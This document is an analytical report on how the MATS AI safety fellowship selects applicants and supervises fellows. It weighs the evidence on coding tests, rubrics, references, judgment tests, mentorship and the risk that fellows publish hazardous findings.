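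Selecting on several qualities at once can also make coding skill and other strengths look negatively related among fellows, even if they go together in the whole pool, because someone who codes badly usually gets in only by being strong in another way. This might explain why mentors gave better coders somewhat lower marks for "mission alignment", meaning commitment to the programme's purpose, in all three rounds (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14).

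MATS's analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The evidence supports this for choices among strong candidates, but it provides very little information about people who cannot code, because few of them got in. In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 people solely for their high coding scores, and five of them made a mentor's list, which is somewhat at odds with the recommendation.

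### What the whole application predicts

Programmes could give each test little weight and rely on the application as a whole, which might predict fellows' performance better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores, education, skills and, for rounds 8 and 9, reviewers' marks into one prediction of each fellow's rating. These features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in round 7, 34% in round 8 and 26% in round 9.

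"Variation explained" measures how much better the application predicts a fellow's rating than guessing the average for everyone. A figure of 34% means that using the application makes the squared errors 34% smaller. The typical error shrinks by less, about 19% in round 8, 14% in round 9 and 4% in round 7, so someone who had read the application would predict a fellow's rating only slightly better than someone who had not.

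Two biases affect these figures, in opposite directions. Leaving out rejected applicants makes applications look less informative than they are. Using many features to fit a small group makes them look more informative, because some of the fit is luck. The regressions covered only 55 to 67 people. If they used all the features listed (five for round 7 and nine for the later rounds), random numbers would have explained about 9% of the variation in round 7, 14% in round 8 and 17% in round 9. The usual correction for this would lower the regressions' own figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. Finding out which bias is larger would require ratings of people whom MATS rejected.

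MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* found that, of the individual features, a reviewer's mark for an applicant's publication record was the most consistently related to later ratings and later publications. The mark helps identify people who will publish, but it favours those who have already had the chance to do so.

No one has yet compared the summer 2026 rubric with mentors' ratings. The nearest substitute is a five-hour task that Anthropic and OpenAI designed independently of the rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the two scores among the 87 people who completed the task, with a confidence interval of −0.17 to 0.26. A low correlation was to be expected because all 87 had already passed several stages. A more informative result is that 29% of the 80 people rejected after the task still made some other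 mentor's list. Mentors in different streams evidently want different things, which limits how well any one score could predict their choices.

This difficulty also arises outside AI safety. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that applicants' credentials did not predict their performance in American programmes that train doctors as researchers.

### Mentors' ratings as a measure of success

Mentors' ratings are themselves an imperfect measure of research. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests whether these are separate qualities by finding the single combined score that captures the most variation in the four ratings. In rounds 6 to 9, that score captured between 60% and 69% of the variation. It would have captured about 25% if the ratings were unrelated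 and 100% if they were identical.

Part of the overlap may be real, since people who know the field well may also do better research in it. But part may come from the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every specific mark. A mentor pleased with a fellow's experiments may give a high mark for mission alignment without thinking much about it. This matters for screening, because a very capable fellow with poor judgment or doubtful motives should get high marks on some measures and low marks on others. The ratings may capture some of this difference, since a second factor accounts for a further 21% to 23% of the variation, but no one has checked what that factor represents.

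Mentors' average ratings also give little sign that changes in selection have helped much. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten for rounds 6 to 9, and finds no clear improvement. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in round 8 to 40% in round 9, when MATS introduced some central review. However, the mentors and the way MATS calculated the overall score also changed between rounds, so the rise could have nothing to do with who got in.

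### Sixty junior researchers, rated twice

MATS's data cover only people who applied to one programme. Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, describes the 60 assessments that Thomas-Walters cites, a small piece of evidence from outside that programme. The anonymous senior researcher listed junior people already motivated by AI safety whom they had met before 2021. They gave each person two marks out of ten, one for how promising the person had seemed when they met and one for how promising the person seemed now, often after searching online for what the person had done since.

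The average change was 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the people moved up or down by more than that. Most marks were between 5 and 8, so a change of 1.37 points could easily take someone from the middle of the group to near the top.

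The researcher who made these ratings advises against taking them too seriously, having given both marks in hindsight. Knowing how someone turned out tends to colour memories of how they first seemed, which would make the two marks too similar. The true first impressions were therefore probably even less reliable than 1.37 suggests. But they came from single meetings, and a programme with work samples and references should do better. Some reviewers have little time to use such material, though. Chan notes that first-round readers for Berkeley's AI doctoral programme, a leading one, have about ten minutes per application.

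### Rejecting the weakest applicants

Even if applications can't identify the best researchers, they may still identify people who are unlikely to do well, and the rubric results give this some support. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. Some low scorers still reached mentors, presumably through another track or a special route, so we can compare how often mentors chose low and high scorers.

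| Rubric score | Reached mentors | Made a mentor's list | Share of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third fifth | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The rubric had an AUC of 0.68 among the people who reached mentors. Its AUC for all empirical applicants is 0.82, but this overstates its performance. Mentors seldom saw the people the rubric rejected, so almost every rejection counts as correct.

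The table supports using the rubric to decide which applications mentors look at first, but not to set a strict cutoff among those who now reach mentors. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends automatically rejecting the bottom 30% to 40% of this group, on the grounds that almost none of them get chosen. But in the accompanying figures, which cover 575 people, the lowest-scoring 30% included 32 of the 130 whom mentors put on a list. A cutoff there would have saved mentors from reading 173 applications but excluded about a quarter of the people they wanted. Some of the 32 may have come through separate selection processes, but a programme should find out how many before it adopts the rule.

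Even the stronger result concerns mentors' preferences. Low scorers rarely become fellows, so nobody has observed how they would perform. The expectation that people whom no mentor wants would do worse on average is reasonable but remains an inference.

### Barriers by design

A programme can also discourage unsuitable people from applying. In 2023, MATS responded to critics who feared that rapid recruitment would supply talent to capabilities research and lower the quality of thinking in the field. It said it deliberately made itself less attractive than comparable programmes in the AI industry. It paid much less than its typical fellow could earn in an industry internship, though more than academia. Applicants had to engage seriously with difficult questions about AI safety, and fellows needed to know the material in a standard introductory course. MATS also advertised mainly by word of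 mouth and through AI safety groups and websites.

Barriers like these lead applicants to screen themselves out, so the programme doesn't have to identify their motives. Someone who mainly wants a well-paid job in AI has better options and may not bother to apply. But low pay also puts off people with families or debts, and a knowledge requirement puts off people who have never heard of the course. MATS has not published an estimate of how many people of either kind it deterred.

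MATS estimated, without giving data, that one more typical fellow working on safety does enough good to offset the harm from 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities work adds little to the danger and that safety research has more easy gains left. In the break-even rule, the harm *H* from a typical capabilities researcher would then be only a tenth to a fifth of the value *V* of a good fellow. A barrier would be worthwhile only if it kept out at least 5 to 10 people bound for capabilities research for every good fellow it lost. Few barriers are likely to be that precise. Low pay might still be justified as a way to save money, and with so many applicants, someone else can usually take a lost fellow's place. The estimate also concerns typical researchers, and one exceptional researcher could do far more harm.

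MATS has since lowered some of these barriers. Its general application form is shorter, and applicants no longer need prior AI safety experience, although MATS still expects them to know the main arguments about AI risk and be committed to reducing it. The stipend rose from $15,000 for 12 weeks in the summer 2026 round to $19,200 for winter 2027, plus housing. Mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make the fellowship a good way into the industry, so modest pay probably deters careerists less than it used to.

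Admission to MATS has become much more competitive. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%, but that round's shorter application form makes it hard to compare with either 2025 figure.

### Skill and harm

A lower acceptance rate can make a programme look safer without making it safer. Suppose 2% of applicants would do serious harm, and this is unrelated to their research skill. If a programme selects only on skill, about 2% of its fellows would do serious harm, whether it accepts a third of applicants or one in twenty. In an intake of 126, that is two or three people.

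Nobody has tested whether harm and skill are unrelated. The rubric has no component for the risk that someone will do damage, and MATS's analysis measures success by mentors' choices, mentors' ratings and publications. A fellow who released a hazardous finding could do well on all of these measures. Weak researchers may do some kinds of harm more often, such as wasting a mentor's time or mistaking a poor test for proof that a model is safe, and admission tests could reduce those. Skill makes other kinds of harm worse. For example, the MATS project on how models refuse harmful requests was good enough that people who wanted to strip the safeguards from open models could use it.

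## Selecting for judgment and motives

A skilled researcher can still do harm, so a programme that wants to prevent it also needs evidence of applicants' judgment, and perhaps of their motives, both of which are harder to test than coding. Good judgment means being able to tell which work is worth doing, which could do harm, and when to ask others. Motives matter because someone with excellent judgment can use it for ends the programme doesn't share.

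### What a test of judgment would cover

A researcher with good judgment chooses worthwhile problems, foresees how other people might misuse the results, knows the limits of their own knowledge, and consults someone before taking a step they can't reverse. These abilities don't always go together. A person may be excellent at recognizing important problems and still post a hazardous result without asking anyone.

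In a review of its winter 2023–24 round, MATS named "taste" as one of three qualities it looks for in fellows. It defined taste broadly, including how to balance risks such as advances in capabilities and when to stop a line of research. The tests it ran in summer 2026 covered less of this. Applicants assessed a research direction in one exercise and answered one question about which AI risks matter most. Going by MATS's descriptions, no test was designed to measure whether applicants foresee misuse or know when to consult others.

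Knowing the limits of one's knowledge should be the easiest of these abilities to score. A programme can ask applicants for probabilities on factual questions and check whether the things they call 80% likely are true about 80% of the time. MATS does not mention a calibration or forecasting test in its analyses of its selection process. It is unclear whether other AI safety programmes use such tests.

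### Ranking AI risks

In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks, then scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' choices. The scores predicted moderately well who would make a mentor's list (AUC 0.646). The share of applicants who made a list rose steadily from 3.8% in the lowest-scoring fifth to 15.1% in the highest.

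If MATS had rejected everyone in the lowest fifth, it would have removed 449 applications and lost about 17 of the roughly 190 people mentors listed, which is a fairly small loss. But like the main rubric's results, these figures measure mentors' preferences, not harm.

It is also unclear what the score measures. It might reflect judgment about which dangers matter, how much of the field's writing an applicant has read, or whether the applicant agrees with whoever set the reference order. If familiarity explained the result, other signs of familiarity should also predict mentors' choices. The number of types of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted them (AUC 0.525), and the length of involvement did somewhat better (0.597). Familiarity may therefore explain part of the link, but probably not all. These measures are crude, though, because someone can read widely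 without joining anything.

It is harder to rule out that the score measures only agreement with the reference order. The mentors work in the field whose views that order presumably represents, and they may prefer applicants who share those views. If they do, such a score would still predict their choices. MATS's analysis doesn't include the order or the reasons for it. A better check would be to see whether high scorers later choose better projects, or to have graders mark applicants' reasons without seeing their rankings.

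The score's AUC was still 0.612 among empirical applicants whose applications reached mentors, which gives little support to MATS's conclusion that the score is useful mainly before that point. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds that adding the score to the main rubric raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, although the confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

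The question is very easy to coach because it has a single best answer, which applicants can pass on to each other and a language model could probably guess fairly well. The top fifth already averaged 94.8 out of 100. *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection* (Lievens, Buyse and colleagues, 2012) estimated that coaching raised scores on tests built around workplace dilemmas by about half a standard deviation, enough to lift an average candidate above about 69% of uncoached ones. Memorising the best ranking could help far more, and a dishonest applicant would have a strong incentive to do it.

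### The research-taste exercise

Many of MATS's empirical streams also used a research-taste exercise, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction in what MATS calls the "nanobot scenario". According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took the exercise.

| Grade | People | Made a mentor's list | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64.4 |
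| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 34.6 |
| Cheated | 24 | 12% | 64.2 |

The exercise had an AUC of 0.634, about the same as the main rubric's 0.624 for the same people. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so the exercise seems to measure something that the rubric misses. Using both raised the AUC to 0.669, but the confidence interval again just includes zero gain. Scores also overlapped heavily. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives averages of 54.2 for people who made a list and 50.4 for those who did not. Mentors apparently knew the results, so some of the agreement between the exercise and their choices may exist because they used the scores to choose.

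The people MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well as those in the top grade. An applicant with a good language model can therefore appear to have excellent taste, so the exercise is informative only if the programme can prevent or detect such misuse.

A well-founded flag for cheating may be better evidence of an applicant's motives than anything they write about their motives, because it records what they did. MATS says mentors did not list the flagged applicants, but its table shows they listed 3 of the 24. Those mentors may have had good reasons, since a flag can be wrong. But with so many applicants for each place, MATS would have lost little by investigating all 24 and replacing anyone whose cheating it confirmed.

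### Experts as the answer key

A test of research taste has to take its correct answers from expert opinion, which is a problem if experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts disagree. For the study, an AI model wrote 135 short proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

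Agreement here means that two researchers preferred the same proposal from a pair they had not discussed with each other. Researchers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final test set | 77% |

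The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance. A programme should therefore be wary of letting a language model grade research taste without human checks.

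Discussion alone did not increase agreement, but it seems to have made researchers' confidence a better predictor of it. Before discussion, their strongly confident judgments matched other people's 59% of the time, and their weakly confident ones 56%. Afterwards the figures were 68% and 46%, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Talking to a colleague may have helped people recognise which of their judgments were sound, which would be a reason to consult others before acting.

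A simple model shows what this means for an admissions test. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Agreement of 53% implies that each expert is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. If one expert's answers are used as the answer key, an applicant with perfect judgment would score only 62% on the first kind of question and 80% on the second. An applicant as good as the experts would score 53% or 68%. A test would need about 2,200 questions of the first kind, or about 60 of the second, to reliably distinguish an applicant as good as the experts from someone who guesses.

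A programme can improve the answer key by pooling opinions. In the same model, the majority view of nine experts who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 78% of the time. But this works only if their mistakes are independent. Experts who share a false assumption will confidently agree on a wrong answer. Baig and colleagues measured agreement, but nobody has checked whether the proposals that researchers preferred would have led to better research. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the answers in the final set.

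A programme could use only questions on which experts agree, but it would lose many of the hardest ones. Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. The last two kinds of disagreement are about judgment. A test without contested questions can identify applicants who miss what most experienced researchers notice, so it can set a minimum standard. It is less useful for ranking strong applicants, because it can't identify someone with better judgment than the experts.

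### References

A former colleague may know whether an applicant asks for advice, admits mistakes and keeps confidences. AI safety employers rely heavily on this kind of evidence. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, the dominant signal in hiring at technical organisations is direct experience of working with someone or an endorsement from a trusted colleague.

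MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts referees by where they work. Of the applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, 19.6% made a mentor's list, compared with 7.2% of the others. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the others include 412 people with no recorded reference, many of whom had dropped out or failed an early stage. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to about 8.9%.

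The remaining gap could mean that these applicants were better, or that mentors trust people they know. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looks at how 86 fellows in the previous round performed. Those with a referee at an AI safety organisation received slightly higher ratings from their mentors, 7.65 compared with 7.31. But once reviewers' scores were taken into account, the type of referee did not help predict mentors' ratings. Fellows with a referee in academic AI research received lower ratings than the rest (7.18 compared with 7.67), although in summer 2026 such applicants were more likely than others to make a mentor's list. The groups are small, so either difference in ratings could be due to chance.

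Both analyses cover only who the referee was, so they can't show whether what referees write reveals poor judgment. Evidence from medical training is discouraging. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* (MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that places references and personal statements among the least effective selection tools. A programme might learn more by phoning referees and asking about specific incidents, such as a time when the applicant delayed or withheld a result. This would favour applicants with contacts in the field, unless the programme gave equal weight to referees from outside it.

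### What employers have learned about predicting performance

Hiring research has studied far more people than any AI safety programme could. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises how well common methods predict job performance, which studies usually measure by supervisors' ratings. A structured interview puts the same planned questions to every candidate. A work sample is a piece of the actual job. A situational judgment test describes a dilemma and asks what to do, and an integrity test asks about honesty and attitudes to rule-breaking.

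| Method | Average correlation with performance | Low end across settings | Top-half scorers who perform in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Situational judgment test | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |

About one setting in ten falls below the low end. The last column converts the average correlation to a percentage, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%.

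Earlier summaries gave higher figures, such as 0.54 for work samples. Much of the difference comes from a large correction that researchers used to apply to every study to account for the absence of rejected applicants, an absence that also distorts MATS's data. Sackett and colleagues argue that correcting every study this way was a mistake, because about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, and employers had rarely used that test to hire them.

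Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran objected that studies of applicants and of existing employees find similar correlations, which suggests that both need similar corrections. Sackett, Berry and colleagues respond in *A reply to commentaries* that in some studies of applicants, employers never used the scores to hire. They cite an older review in which cognitive tests correlated 0.34 with performance among existing employees and 0.26 among people hired partly on the test. Their argument is persuasive, but it does not settle the exact size of the correction for each method. For a fellowship, it is more useful to know that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones in both the old figures and the new.

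These methods could cover the parts of judgment that current tests leave out. An interviewer could ask every applicant about a time when they decided not to share something, and mark the answers against a guide. For a work sample, a programme could give applicants a draft paper containing a hazardous detail, ask for general comments, and see who raises the hazard unprompted. Applicants could not prepare for this task as easily as for a ranking question, at least until past applicants told others about it.

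A situational judgment test could describe a fellow who finds an easy way to remove a model's safeguards two days before a deadline. Most applicants would guess that they should consult their mentor, so the wrong options would need to be tempting. In *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*, scores for recognising what one should *not* do tracked related measures more closely than scores for recognising the right action, which suggests that the wrong options deserve particular care.

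### Predicting misconduct

Good performance and good conduct are different outcomes, and a test may predict one better than the other. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on Sackett's work, argues that the match between what a test measures and the outcome it should predict is a key factor. MacIntosh and colleagues found this in tests where applicants write or record their own answers to dilemmas. The average correlation was 0.32 with outcomes that closely matched the test and 0.17 with others. (The lead author works in industry, and the tests are a commercial product.)

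Integrity tests are the most direct attempt to predict misconduct at work, such as theft. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues found in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* that scores had a correlation of 0.42 with self-reported misconduct, but only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records and 0.11 with reports from others. One likely reason is that people who are frank about bad behaviour on the test are also frank when reporting their own misconduct. Employers' records miss undetected misconduct, which could lower the correlation, so the true figure may lie in between.

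Results also differ by who ran the study. Studies by the tests' publishers found an average correlation of 0.27 between test scores and job performance, while other studies found 0.12. An earlier review, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, had put the correlation at 0.41. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the lower estimates came from a partial set of studies and included scales that were not integrity tests.

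The difference between a correlation of 0.15 and one of 0.42 matters a great deal when harm is rare. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 20 are harmful. Suppose a programme rejects the 100 with the worst integrity scores. If the test correlates 0.15 with a tendency to do harm, and both follow a bell curve, the programme will stop 3 or 4 harmful people and about 96 good ones. This would be worthwhile only if a harmful person did about 27 times as much harm as a good person does good. With a correlation of 0.42, the programme would stop about 8 harmful people, and the ratio needed would fall to about 12. Even the lower ratio depends on a test designed to detect theft and absenteeism working equally well for careless publication or false assurances of safety, which nobody has shown.

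Medical schools have tried to predict lapses that are closer to errors of judgment. *Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training* (Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues, 2025) followed 705 students at Nottingham, about 65 of whom had a recorded lapse in professional conduct. A judgment test taken on application did not significantly predict lapses. Each standard deviation of improvement on a test at the end of the second year was associated with 36% lower odds of a lapse.

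They conclude that such tests work best during training. That is plausible, because students by then understand the situations they will face, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The admission test's estimated effect was a 15% reduction in the odds, and the reported significance level implies a range from about 39% lower to 19% higher, so the admission test could be as good as the later one. Some lapses may also have happened before the second-year test.

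Larger samples do not necessarily solve this problem. In *Evidence-based appraisal of situational judgement tests (revisited)*, Sahota, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), one of whom works for a work-psychology consultancy, examined a national study of whether judgment scores predict disciplinary action against doctors. The study included only 65 disciplined doctors, and the team calculated that it had about a 27% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect. An AI safety programme with a hundred or so fellows a round would be much less likely to detect one.

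Ordinary tests of competence may also help predict harm in some fields. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) linked poor results in postgraduate exams to sanctions from the medical regulator. A doctor who lacks knowledge can injure a patient directly, but the parallel in AI safety holds only for harms caused by weak research, such as false assurances.

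### Shared concern and conformity

Selecting people who are worried about catastrophic risk could help because mentors and reviewers see only part of what a researcher does. A person who cares about preventing a disaster has a reason to report an awkward result or turn down a better-paid job in capabilities research, even if nobody is checking. In a memo mentioned in MATS's analysis, Chris Ackerman argues for much stronger filtering on commitment to AI safety. If one in ten alumni goes on to work on capabilities, as in the data Dickens cited, such a filter might prevent some of those moves.

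Concern does not protect anyone against error, however, so a programme that selects for it still has to test judgment separately.

The main objection is that this kind of selection encourages conformity. When a programme scores applicants against a single ranking of risks, it favours people who already hold the field's views. If those views are wrong, it turns away some of the people most likely to notice, and the people it admits may later become mentors and select others like themselves. Applicants also learn to hide their doubts, which makes their answers less informative and is a bad habit for researchers.

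Choosing mentors with different views can reduce this danger. MATS expected to accept 80 fellows for winter 2024–25, but its 87 prospective mentors together asked for 223. It wanted to base its choice of mentors on expert opinions from a range of perspectives within the field. With a varied group of mentors, an applicant with an unusual view of AI risk has some chance of finding one who takes it seriously. A central score works against this if it screens out such applicants before any mentor sees their applications.

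The conformity objection applies much more strongly to rewarding close agreement than to requiring some concern about serious harm. A programme could ask applicants to explain, as a requirement, which harms their own work might cause, and mark the reasoning instead of the conclusion. It could treat an unusual risk ranking as a reason for an interview. MATS could track the 17 or so low scorers who made a mentor's list in summer 2026, to see whether those who became fellows did worse work than the others.

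## Mentorship and gradual responsibility

Once a fellow joins a programme, a mentor can watch them at work, and can change a risky project without taking away their place.

### How a mentor can prevent harm

A mentor's influence begins with the choice of project. In the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, mentors most often shaped the fellow's project, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. MATS now has fellows and mentors develop research directions together, and fellows become more independent as the programme goes on. A mentor who sees that a question would mainly help people build more powerful models can suggest a safer one before the fellow starts work on it.

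MATS then requires a written plan. In winter 2023–24, fellows had to describe the threat their research addressed, explain how the work would reduce it, and list their planned activities and outputs. Former fellows graded the plans, giving up to 20 points for the threat and up to 40 for each of the other parts. The median total was 76 out of 100. Writing the plan may show a fellow that the project wouldn't help much, and a grader may spot a gap in the reasoning. But none of the three parts covered harm the project itself might do, so a fellow could probably score well without considering who might misuse the results. MATS could fix this by adding a question about such harm.

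It is unclear how much the grades mean. In *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, MATS compares them with mentors' ratings of the same fellows and describes the correlation as weak and falling from round to round. Graders see only a document, not the work that mentors see, so the two groups may be judging different things.

Regular meetings can catch errors that nobody foresaw when planning the project. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours a week of contact with their mentor. How much this helps depends on what they review together. A mentor who hears only a summary is unlikely to notice a coding mistake that makes a dangerous model look safe.

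MATS also employs research managers, who can notice problems that the mentor misses. It tried this in autumn 2023 with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each fellow every week, asked about progress and obstacles, and sent Perez a written report. MATS now gives every fellow a research manager. One mentor liked having a check on anything a fellow did not say directly, and another said that without the manager they would have caught small problems much later or not at all. Both meant ordinary research difficulties, but a manager could notice worries about misuse in the same way.

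Fellows may hide problems from a mentor who helps decide whether they can stay on. For this reason, MATS kept its support staff separate from evaluation in 2023. Research managers who report to mentors weaken that separation, although MATS planned to pass on information only with the fellow's consent. Fellows can also talk to a community manager, who handles conflicts and wellbeing. In winter 2023–24, one fellow said the community manager had directed them to people who could discuss "dual use concerns", meaning the possibility that others would use the research to cause harm.

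Finally, the mentor reads drafts and can advise on whether and how to release the results before any formal review. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, supervised the project on how models refuse harmful requests. He lists it as a highlight of past fellows' work and says it inspired projects at several AI companies, including a paper from Meta on a fix. Experienced supervision did not prevent others from using this line of work to strip safeguards from open models, though reasonable people can disagree about whether publishing it was wrong.

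### Short trials before long commitments

A programme can also limit harm by giving people responsibility in stages. Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and write up what they learned. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced places for about 32 people in a five-week online exploration phase, from 2 February to 6 March 2026, about 8 of whom would go on to the 12-week programme. In the previous round's exploration phase, participants prepared part-time for three weeks, then worked in pairs on a full-time research sprint for two weeks. Nanda chose who would continue, based largely on the results of the sprint.

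This arrangement saves a lot of supervision. In the previous round, Nanda planned to meet each pair for an hour and a half a week during the main programme, or 18 hours in total. Supervising all 32 people this way would take 288 hours, compared with 72 hours for the 8 who continue. (The exploration phase takes some of Nanda's time too.)

Two weeks of real research should show much more about how someone works than an application does, but probably not how they would handle a hazardous finding, because few people come across one in that time. In a made-up example where a researcher comes across such findings at random, once a year on average, the chance of at least one in *w* weeks is 1 − e^(−*w*/52).

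| Stages completed | Weeks observed | Chance of at least one hazardous finding |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration phase | 5 | 9% |
| Exploration phase and main programme | 17 | 28% |
| Both, plus a 6-month extension | 43 | 56% |
| Both, plus a 12-month extension | 69 | 73% |

On these numbers, even a mentor who noticed everything would see fewer than a third of fellows handle a hazard before the extension began. A programme that wants this evidence sooner would have to create the situation, for example by including a risky result in a practice project.

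People who do not get past the exploration phase may well stay in the field. In round 8, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped 8 to 10 write papers based on their sprint projects. This helps find people whom one mentor overlooked. It also means the trial controls access to Nanda's time more than it controls entry to AI safety.

The extension is the longest stage and, by MATS's calculation, makes up about 60% of the total time that fellows spend in the programme. MATS decides who may continue into it based on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of work from the first 12 weeks, and about 75% of fellows do. Fellows also have the most freedom during this stage. After the four-month extension in 2024, MATS reported that mentors had been less involved than in the main programme. About three quarters of the fellows had published results in some form, and many said the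 extension was often the only stage in which they produced work that others could easily assess. Fellows therefore probably make many of their decisions about releasing work when supervision is lightest. A programme could require them to talk to their mentor before releasing anything.

Employers disagree about how long a trial should last. In the 23 interviews from late 2025, MATS heard that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. But some organisations wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many people. A short trial may show whether someone fits a particular team, but preventing harm depends more on what people do when nobody is directing them, which takes longer to find out.

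The interviewees also wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. If mentors added a few lines on how the fellow handled risks and mistakes, future employers and funders would have evidence they can't get from an application form.

### Commitment and later careers

In winter 2023–24, mentors rated how committed each fellow was to reducing AI risk. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows received at least 6. A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by AI risk but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient.

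MATS gave these figures in an online discussion about why so many fellows wanted to work at the leading AI companies. A critic replied that the ratings were not very reassuring, because many of the mentors had themselves chosen to work at those companies or closely with them. MATS then reported that 63% of the fellows rated 5 or lower had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of the rest. It suggested that these mentors were stricter judges, had more fellows with low commitment, or both. The critic thought the second explanation much more likely. The numbers are too small to settle the question. Mentors evaluated 56 fellows that round, so the low-rated group was probably about eight people, five of whom had a mentor at one of these companies.

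Later rounds provide little more evidence of commitment. Mentors still rate "mission alignment", but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* describes a halo effect, so a high mark may partly reflect good research.

People's later work is better evidence of their commitment. In the same discussion, MATS said that 3.7% of surveyed alumni were working on AI capabilities. One alumnus had joined a company's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible. The data Dickens cited in 2025 put the share at 10%. In a round of 120 fellows, these rates would mean about 4 or 12 people. The two figures may cover different people and use different definitions, so the difference between them is not good evidence of a trend.

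More recent figures do not narrow the range much. In January 2026, MATS said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and in another announcement it limited that figure to people who finished before 2025. Neither announcement accounts for the remaining fifth, who could be studying, looking for work or building more capable models. In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS counted people at leading AI companies without separating safety staff from capabilities staff. If these figures are self-reported, they are probably too favourable, partly because someone in a borderline job may describe it as safety work.

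### Evidence from research misconduct

Nobody has tested whether supervision prevents harm in AI safety, but there is some evidence from other sciences. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2007), in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research*, analysed a 2002 survey of biomedical and social scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Replies came from 1,479 early-career researchers (an adjusted response rate of 43%) and 1,768 mid-career researchers (52%). They reported what mentoring and ethics training they had received and whether they had engaged in any of eight categories of problematic behaviour. The analysis controlled for gender, field and type of degree.

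Among early-career researchers, mentoring on ethics, research or personal matters was associated with lower odds of problematic behaviour, while mentoring on finances or professional survival was associated with higher odds. Among mid-career researchers, ethics mentoring was associated with lower odds in only one category, breaches of policy.

These are correlations, and intense competition within a laboratory might lead to both advice on survival and bad behaviour. Because the study compared so many combinations of mentoring and misbehaviour, a few links could also have appeared by chance. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that all mentoring protects against misbehaviour. A mentor who talks mainly about publishing and getting hired may encourage a fellow to overstate a result.

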